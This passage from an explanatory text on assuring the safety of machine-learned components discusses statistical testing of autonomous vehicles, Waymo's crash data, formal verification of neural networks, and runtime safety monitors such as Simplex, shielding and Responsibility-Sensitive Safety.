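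In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the drop to a statistical error. Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new images by the share of workers who selected each one, but estimated that share from only a few workers per image. Some images scored well by luck, so the new images were harder on average than their scores suggested. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. The correction makes the models look better, but it also casts doubt on the measurement, because careful researchers trying to reproduce a test set had made a harder one without realising it. A company that tests in one city and launches in another has far less control over how the two differ.

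### Conformal prediction

A different approach is to let a model give several answers when it is unsure. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the 1990s onwards, turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A common version needs n labelled examples that played no part in training:

1. Give each example a score s(x, y) that is high when the model finds the correct label y unlikely, such as one minus the model's confidence in y.
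2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and let q be the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest (the brackets mean rounding up).
3. For a new input x, return every label y for which s(x, y) ≤ q.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the lowest 950 with 95% probability. This requires the examples to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than independence.

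The 95% guarantee holds even for a poor model, which returns larger sets. A car whose detector returned both "pedestrian" and "cyclist" could slow down for either. But the 95% is an average over all inputs and over possible sets of calibration examples. With any one set of 999 examples, the true figure would usually lie between about 93.5% and 96.5%. Like a detection threshold for all pedestrians, the guarantee can also hide failures on a small group, such as wheelchair users.

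Distribution shift breaks the guarantee unless the team knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become and can weight the examples accordingly. The method also still needs large samples for low error rates. Step 2 needs at least 1/α − 1 examples. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and the set must include every possible label to be safe. An error rate of one in a billion would therefore take about a billion labelled examples.

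### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

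Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so the estimate requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before cars went on sale. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to bound the injury rate at the human level.

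Evidence from outside the road test could reduce the mileage, but a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate, and few people could justify so many numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed for autonomous vehicles, the assessor gives a probability θ that the death rate per mile is at or below an engineering goal ε. The assessor also gives a lower limit that no vehicle could beat. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit these beliefs, the one that leads to the least confidence. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

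θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal has a death rate barely above p, where testing is least likely to expose it. No amount of driving can therefore support a claim that the death rate is below the goal. The guarantee holds for every prior that fits the stated beliefs, provided p is higher than ε, the beliefs are justified, and each mile carries the same risk independently of the others.

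Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate and asked how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a car was at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car met the goal needed 69 million miles, while one who was 10% sure needed 476 million. By the same formula, a starting belief of 50% gives 273 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. The reduction in miles depends entirely on the starting belief. If an assessor claimed 90% but had grounds only for 10%, the justified confidence after 69 million miles would be 19%.

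Deaths during the test can also make CBI require many more miles than the classical method. For a death rate 20% below the human one, with 43 deaths recorded, the classical calculation required about 5 billion miles, while CBI required 79 billion even with a starting belief of 90%.

### What Waymo's miles support

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million required at the national death rate if there are no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. However, Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and freeways.

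The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With 180 events, chance leaves an uncertainty of only about 15% in Waymo's own rate, so the result depends mainly on whether the human figure is a fair comparison. Waymo builds it in four steps:

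1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100.
3. It raises the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.
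4. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most.

The third step is the easiest to question because the national estimate may not fit these cities. Without that step, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction still about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction when it compares crashes in which an airbag opened, and the reduction there is 82%.

The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk and drowsy drivers. The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same surface streets. This is a weaker claim than one about sober, attentive drivers. Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside to injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted of a similar comparison. The airbag figure is less affected by this because Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is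 in the car.

That comparison came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of those crashes was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study is a useful check on Waymo's methods, but it relies on crash reports and mileage from the company, so the two results are not fully independent.

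All these figures are for whole vehicles in their operational design domain, including their sensors, hand-written software and the remote staff who can advise the car. They don't measure how often a learned detector misses a pedestrian, because another part of the system may prevent the crash. They also provide little evidence about driving in snow, which rarely falls in the cities covered.

### Updates during the miles

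Waymo changed its software repeatedly over the 271.3 million miles, and its analysis pools all the releases. The 82% is therefore an average over past versions, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown. Waymo defends pooling as common in road safety research and notes that smaller groups would give weaker statistics. Both points are fair if the aim is to measure the service's record so far. A claim about the current release also needs evidence that it is no worse than the earlier ones.

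The rarer the harm, the longer a company takes to renew a claim from driving alone. The table applies the zero-failure bound to human rates, using Waymo's benchmark for the first two rows and the national death rate for the third.

| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
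| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

If a fleet drove four million miles a week on one release with no such events, it could renew the first claim in two days and the second in a month. The third would take 16 months, and a new release would probably arrive long before then.

Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to carry evidence from one version to the next. The assessor adds a probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that justified its claim. If φ is 100%, the claim applies to the new version without any more driving. If φ is 99%, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than 69 million because the assessor's strong belief about the engineering goal applied to the old version, and for the new one the assessor has only the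 comparison to rely on.

A very long clean record for the old version can even increase the amount of evidence the new version needs. The record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and in the worst case, the new version is less safe if it was. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

Engineers might justify a φ of 99% for a written program by showing that an update touches only the passenger display code, but they would need new tests to support any such figure for a retrained perception model. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy in stages, starting with few cars to limit the risk and adding more as safe miles accumulate.

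## Proving properties of neural networks

Testing can support only modest claims about rare failures, but a proof can cover every input in a stated set. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a given property, has worked for some hand-written programs, including the CompCert compiler. It doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, although the code that runs a network is short and readable. In each layer, the code multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function. An engineer could prove that it does this arithmetic correctly, but the same proof would hold for a good pedestrian detector and a useless one, because the two may differ only in their weights.

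A proof about a written program can follow the branches that the programmer wrote, as in Arnania and colleagues' list example. Networks have branches as well. The most common kind comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Training sets the weights that determine when each ReLU switches. No programmer had a reason for choosing any of these weights, so a proof has to start from their numerical values alone.

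### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Most proofs about networks aim to rule out adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that make a network fail. Tiny changes can have this effect because they add up. Imagine a very simple detector that multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) by a weight, adds the results and answers "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and an attacker shifts every value by 8/255 of the brightness range in the most harmful direction, the total falls by

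3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

An image that scored 0.5 no longer counts as a pedestrian, though most people would hardly notice the change.

A network f is locally robust at an input x, up to a distance δ, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ.

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, so all the values may change by up to δ at once. With δ = 2/255, each value in the small image can take up to five levels, which allows up to 10²¹⁴⁷ different images. Attack programs search this region by following the model's gradients towards a wrong answer. If they find an adversarial example, the network isn't robust at x. If they don't, one may still exist, and only a proof can rule it out.

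### A proof on a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The claim is that y is at most 1 for every allowed input. The simplest method calculates the range of values each layer can take from the ranges of the layer before it. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the method allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, when at least one of them is always zero.

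Splitting the problem into two cases recovers the lost information. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the bound for infinitely many inputs.

Pushing ranges through a network is called bound propagation, and combining it with case splits gives branch and bound:

1. Propagate bounds from the inputs to the output.
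2. If the bounds establish the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, search for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
4. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and start again at step 1 for each case.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Modern tools tighten the bounds by writing each one as a linear function of the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the line that joins its two end points. So h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x₁ and x₂ and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true values usually grow from layer to layer, so tools still need to split.

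Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n undecided ReLUs may need 2ⁿ of them, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast in every case probably doesn't exist. In practice, many ReLUs need no split because the bounds show that their inputs are always positive or always negative.

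### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together needed less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

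Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a fault could still exist between the simulated points. The researchers therefore wrote ten properties to prove. Unlike a pedestrian, an approaching aircraft is easy to describe using the network's inputs, so they could define each property over a range of distances, angles and speeds.

The tool Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property. It lets some ReLU equations fail temporarily, repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. The researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

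| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Low score for "clear of conflict" (low means preferred) with a distant, much slower intruder | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never the worst option in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| After "weak left" with a large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network checked |

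The 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The proof attempt therefore exposed a mistake in the requirement, which shows that attempting a proof is useful for validation as well as verification. The counterexample after "weak left", however, was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

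The proofs were slow. The 41 proofs for the distant intruder took about 110 hours in total, and the attempt to prove one of the ten properties ran out of time. The proofs also cover only the advice, so proving that two aircraft never collide would require a model of how the aircraft respond to it.

### What current tools can prove

Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verification tools on shared networks and properties. For each instance, a tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

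α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it settled 2,575 instances in the main track, about 95%. The figure for 2026 was 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Nearly a third of the 2026 instances used tiny sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, and without those the share falls to 91%.

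| Networks | Parameters | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

Verification tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance, including the property on which Reluplex had timed out.

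The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties let only one pixel change, which probably leaves most of its ReLUs fixed. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The percentages also depend on which instances were chosen. For the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack could find adversarial examples, so 61.5% is the share of a deliberately difficult set. These transformers are still tiny compared with current language models, which have billions of parameters, and the proofs cover changes of only 1/255 in each input value.

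Vibecheck took second place in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it settled 3,108 instances without a wrong answer. This suggests that AI may make verification tools easier to build, though it doesn't change the exponential worst case.

### False proofs

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. Verifiers have bugs, so their users need a way to check their results. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

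Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track in 2026. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. They may also leave out some false proofs, because the organisers can recognise one only if another tool finds a counterexample.

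The transformer instances show how serious that gap is. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have a better method, but its ten wrong answers on other instances give reason to doubt that. No tool found a counterexample for any transformer instance, so a program that reported every instance as proved without checking it would also have received full marks.

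*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem with networks trained to be wrong at secretly chosen points and robust nearly everywhere else. Ordinary attacks therefore miss the 206 planted counterexamples, and a tool must be wrong if it reports a proof for an instance that contains one. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 such instances, but CORA wrongly reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12.

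Whether those proofs counted as false depended on how much numerical error the organisers allowed. At first, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when run on their own machines, and they penalised none of the 30 proofs. They then allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. The number of wrong results rose by 18 for CORA, 12 for NeuralSAT and 19 for another tool, NNV. NNV had reported proofs for 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances, although α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200. For large networks, NNV can use conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and this may explain the conflict.

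Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points but doesn't count against another tool's proof, so two contradictory answers can both score.

Rounding can also make a deployed network behave differently from the one analysed in the proof. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on the machine where they run. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so the attack matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. Verifiers could in principle guard against it by bounding the rounded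 outputs, but the researchers argue that this takes much more computation.

### Certified training

Even a perfect verifier can't prove a false property, and networks trained only for accuracy often aren't robust. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no proofs in 45 instances with traffic sign classifiers. Certified training is meant to produce networks for which a proof exists and is easy to find.

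Ordinary training reduces the loss on each example xᵢ. Certified training also reduces an upper limit U on the loss anywhere within a distance ε of the example:

max L(f(x′; θ), yᵢ) ≤ U(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), over all x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Bound propagation computes U. Because U depends on the weights, training can adjust them to lower it. If U becomes small enough, no allowed change to the input can alter the network's answer for that example.

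This reduces accuracy. In the small network above, simple ranges give y an upper bound of 2, although its true maximum is 1. Training with those ranges would penalise the network for values it can never produce, which would push it towards weights that are easy to bound but may fit the data less well. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks that a 2026 competition organiser trained with a recent version of the method. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

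| Dataset | Largest change to each value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks get well over 90% on CIFAR-10, so protection against changes of 8/255 lowers accuracy by more than 30 points, and most test images still have no certificate. A developer of a pedestrian detector would have to ask whether the extra misses on ordinary images do more harm than the attacks the training prevents.

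The verifier's speed also limits certified accuracy. A wider network for changes of 2/255 was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier certified only 60.3% of images. For another 14.3%, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds. If it had certified them all, the wider network would have had higher certified accuracy than the narrower one. Across the six networks in the study, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time, using nearly five weeks of computation.

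### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't analyse the network's internals, so it also works for large models. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the answer when a large majority of the copies agree.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter made this precise in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the same answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same for every x′ with

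‖x′ − x‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The distance ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

The system cannot run every noisy copy, so it has to estimate p from a sample, and the zero-failure bound applies again. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.69. A million copies with the same answer would raise the radius only to 1.13. Unlike a sound proof, each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

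Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with a network that classified 67% correctly, compared with the usual 76% or so for that type of network. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified share to 71% by using a pretrained generative model to remove the noise before classification. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 brightness values, each scaled from 0 to 1, so a change of radius 0.5 spread equally across them can move each by only a third of one brightness level out of 255. Running the network thousands of times per image may also be too slow for a car that must respond within a fraction of a second.

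### What the proofs leave out

A proof can cover only a property that has been formally specified, and nobody has a formal specification for "is a pedestrian". Local robustness is used as a substitute. It requires the network's answer to stay the same under small changes to one image, so a detector can pass by missing the same pedestrian every time, as in the fog tests. A proof for one image also guarantees nothing about the next. The car could run a new proof for each camera image if there were time, but this would establish only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

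Researchers have tried to replace arbitrary pixel changes with more meaningful ones. One set of 100 competition instances covers movements of an indoor camera, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them in 2026. But the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, much smaller than the vibration of a moving car.

Another set uses a generative network to produce the images. Its inputs are a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and its output is a camera view of a vehicle that far ahead. The property to prove is that a second network, given this image, estimates roughly the same distance. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so an engineer can specify the property in metres instead of pixels. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 instances and found counterexamples for 12. A proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated input ranges. It covers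 real camera images only if the generator can produce those too, which the proof does not show.

The sentence classifiers have a similar problem. Some of them recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The researchers reworded each question in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. A proof covers the whole box, but a new wording may fall outside it, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no actual sentence. Neither result verifies the language model that produced the numbers.

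Proofs are much more informative when the inputs are measurements with a fixed meaning. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to fall within a stated range whenever the sensor readings fall within their own ranges. Several tools settled all 62 of the Collins instances in 2026. For small control systems with two to six variables, tools can check a property over the entire range of states, and the check can include a model of how the system moves.

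Such proofs have a clear advantage over road testing when a model changes. Retraining invalidates the old proof, but for a network like ACAS Xu the team can rerun the verifier in minutes. The competition's new format for properties can also refer to several networks at once, so a team could in principle prove that a new version gives the same answers as the old one throughout a region of inputs, which would rule out negative flips there.

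### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of assurance to much more capable systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Seshia were among the co-authors. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. If π is the AI system, φ the safety specification and W the set of possible worlds in the model, one form of the guarantee is

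P(φ holds when π acts in w) ≥ 1 − ε, for every w in W.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to become at least as safety-critical as today's critical infrastructure, and want them to meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate the guarantee themselves.

The world model is the most obvious weak point, because it can omit the same cases that a simulation can, such as pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. For a system that advises people or manages a company, the model would have to describe how people react, and no existing theory predicts that with nearly the required precision. Writing the safety specification is at least as difficult, because "harm" is harder to define than "pedestrian".

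A world model can be inexact and still support a proof, as long as it includes everything that could happen, but a model that cautious would make the car too slow to be much use. If engineers allowed for a pedestrian stepping out anywhere, at any speed up to 3 metres per second, someone standing one metre from the lane could enter it in a third of a second. A car that reacted instantly and braked at 7 m/s² could stop in that time only if it were travelling at about 5 mph or less. A model that assigns probabilities to people's movements would allow higher speeds, but someone would have to justify the probabilities, which again raises the problem of collecting enough evidence about rare events.

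The approach is more convincing in narrow settings such as ACAS Xu. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more broadly that their research directions could plausibly give feasible guarantees while keeping AI systems competitive. The VNN-COMP results support this only for small networks or narrow properties.

Since 2024, progress has been easiest to see in the proof tools, where the competition measures it every year. The generator that draws vehicles at a given distance is, in a sense, a very small world model, but nothing comparable exists for the open-ended settings that motivated the proposal.

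Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and another co-author, suggests a way around the difficulty of verifying large networks. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argues against assuming that people will deploy powerful networks directly. The networks could instead write ordinary programs together with proofs. He reports success rates from 27% to 82% on this task, depending on the programming language. This would help with tasks in a car that engineers can already specify, such as calculating a safe braking distance, but not with recognising pedestrians.

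## Monitoring and limiting a learned component in operation

Engineers can accept that a learned component will sometimes err, and verify a simpler mechanism that limits the harm. For example, a program that calculates a car's braking distance can be small enough to prove correct, even when the network that steers the car is not. The mechanism's limits define a safety envelope, the set of situations in which the learned component may act freely. A runtime monitor checks the system as it runs and intervenes when a condition no longer holds, ideally before the system leaves the envelope.

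The proof covers the mechanism and not the network, so it can remain valid after retraining. Negative flips may make the monitor intervene more often, but they don't invalidate the proof.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, predates the wide use of neural networks. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without endangering the equipment. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea, because its sophisticated flight controller has a simpler backup based on the older 747's. With a learned controller, Simplex works as follows:

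1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. A simple, verified fallback controller stands ready to take over. Engineers calculate its recoverable region R, which contains every state from which it can keep the system safe.
3. At each check, a switching rule works out which states the system could reach before the next check if the learned controller stayed in charge.
4. If all those states lie in R, the learned controller continues. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

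If s is the present state and Δ the time between checks, the learned controller may continue only if

Reach(s, Δ) ⊆ R.

The rule must allow for what the learned component could do before the next check, because a switch at the edge of R can come too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 metres to stop. If the rule switches only when the gap falls to 33.3 metres, and the gap is 34 metres at one check, the learned controller keeps control and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At the next check, 0.1 seconds later, the gap is 32.0 metres, but the car could be travelling at 20.3 m/s and need 34.3 metres to stop. The fallback then brakes, but the car hits the obstacle at about 12 mph. A correct rule adds the 2 metres travelled between checks to the new stopping distance and switches at about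 36.4 metres.

When Uber's car in Tempe identified the emergency, it was already too close to stop, so it was outside the recoverable region of any fallback that could only brake.

### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may do something dangerous before it has learned not to. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a variant of the envelope for this setting in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shield blocks individual unsafe actions during and after training and lets the agent choose among the rest. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice.

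An algorithm builds the shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. It treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. The shield permits only actions after which the agent can still avoid breaking the rule.

In a simplified version of their water tank example, the tank must never hold more than 100 litres, and an open valve adds up to 2 litres a second. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. Opening it at 97 litres keeps the tank under the limit for the first second but could bring it to 103 litres by the third. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 94 litres. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow despite the proof.

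### A safe following distance

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, wrote an envelope for driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It includes rules for lane changes, right of way and hidden road users, but its simplest rule sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

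d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max.

If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², then

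d = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond by braking until the distance is safe again.

The formula assumes that the distance and both speeds are correct, although a learned component may have estimated them. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s and the perception system estimates 20, the safe distance is 32.9 metres, and a car that keeps 22 metres is nearly 11 metres too close. Proving the formula correct does not prevent this error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose combining several sensing subsystems whose errors are almost independent, so that a dangerous mistake would require two of them to fail together. But Butler and Finelli's objection to multiple versions of a program also applies here, because independence is very hard to test at the failure rates a car needs.

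RSS also assumes that other drivers stay within limits. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the last term disappears and the safe distance becomes 47 metres. A car that follows every rule can still be hit from behind, so RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a crash.

Somebody also has to choose the values that the proof assumes. If the rear car can only count on braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 40 metres instead of 22. A car that always left that much room would invite other drivers to cut in, but a shorter distance would make the proof apply to fewer real situations.

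### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also monitor the inputs to a learned component and distrust the component's output when an input is unlike the training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the model's confidence in its top answer is low. This often fails because a classifier's confidence only reflects how an input compares across the classes it was trained on. A detector trained to label objects as "car", "cyclist" or "pedestrian" may give a shopping trolley one of these labels with high confidence because the trolley looks much more like that class than the other two.

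Other monitors store the network's internal features for the training images and raise an alarm if a new image's features are far from the nearest stored ones. The SMIRK emergency braking system uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images. If the autoencoder rebuilds an image badly, SMIRK treats the image as unfamiliar and doesn't brake. That is reasonable when a human driver is in charge and needless braking is the main danger, but a driverless car would need a different response.

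Researchers often score such monitors by taking one familiar and one unfamiliar image at random and counting how often the monitor rates the unfamiliar one as more anomalous. Random guessing would score 50%. On OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, the confidence monitor for a standard ImageNet classifier scored about 85% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the known classes, but only 76% when they were similar. SCALE, a method that Kai Xu and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, raised these scores to about 97% and 81%.

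The 81% is less impressive in use. The table shows what a monitor with that score would do at two alarm thresholds, assuming that 1,000 of 100,000 images are unfamiliar and that the suspicion scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width.

| Image and result | Strict threshold | Sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, alarm | 350 | 770 |
| Unfamiliar, no alarm (miss) | 650 | 230 |
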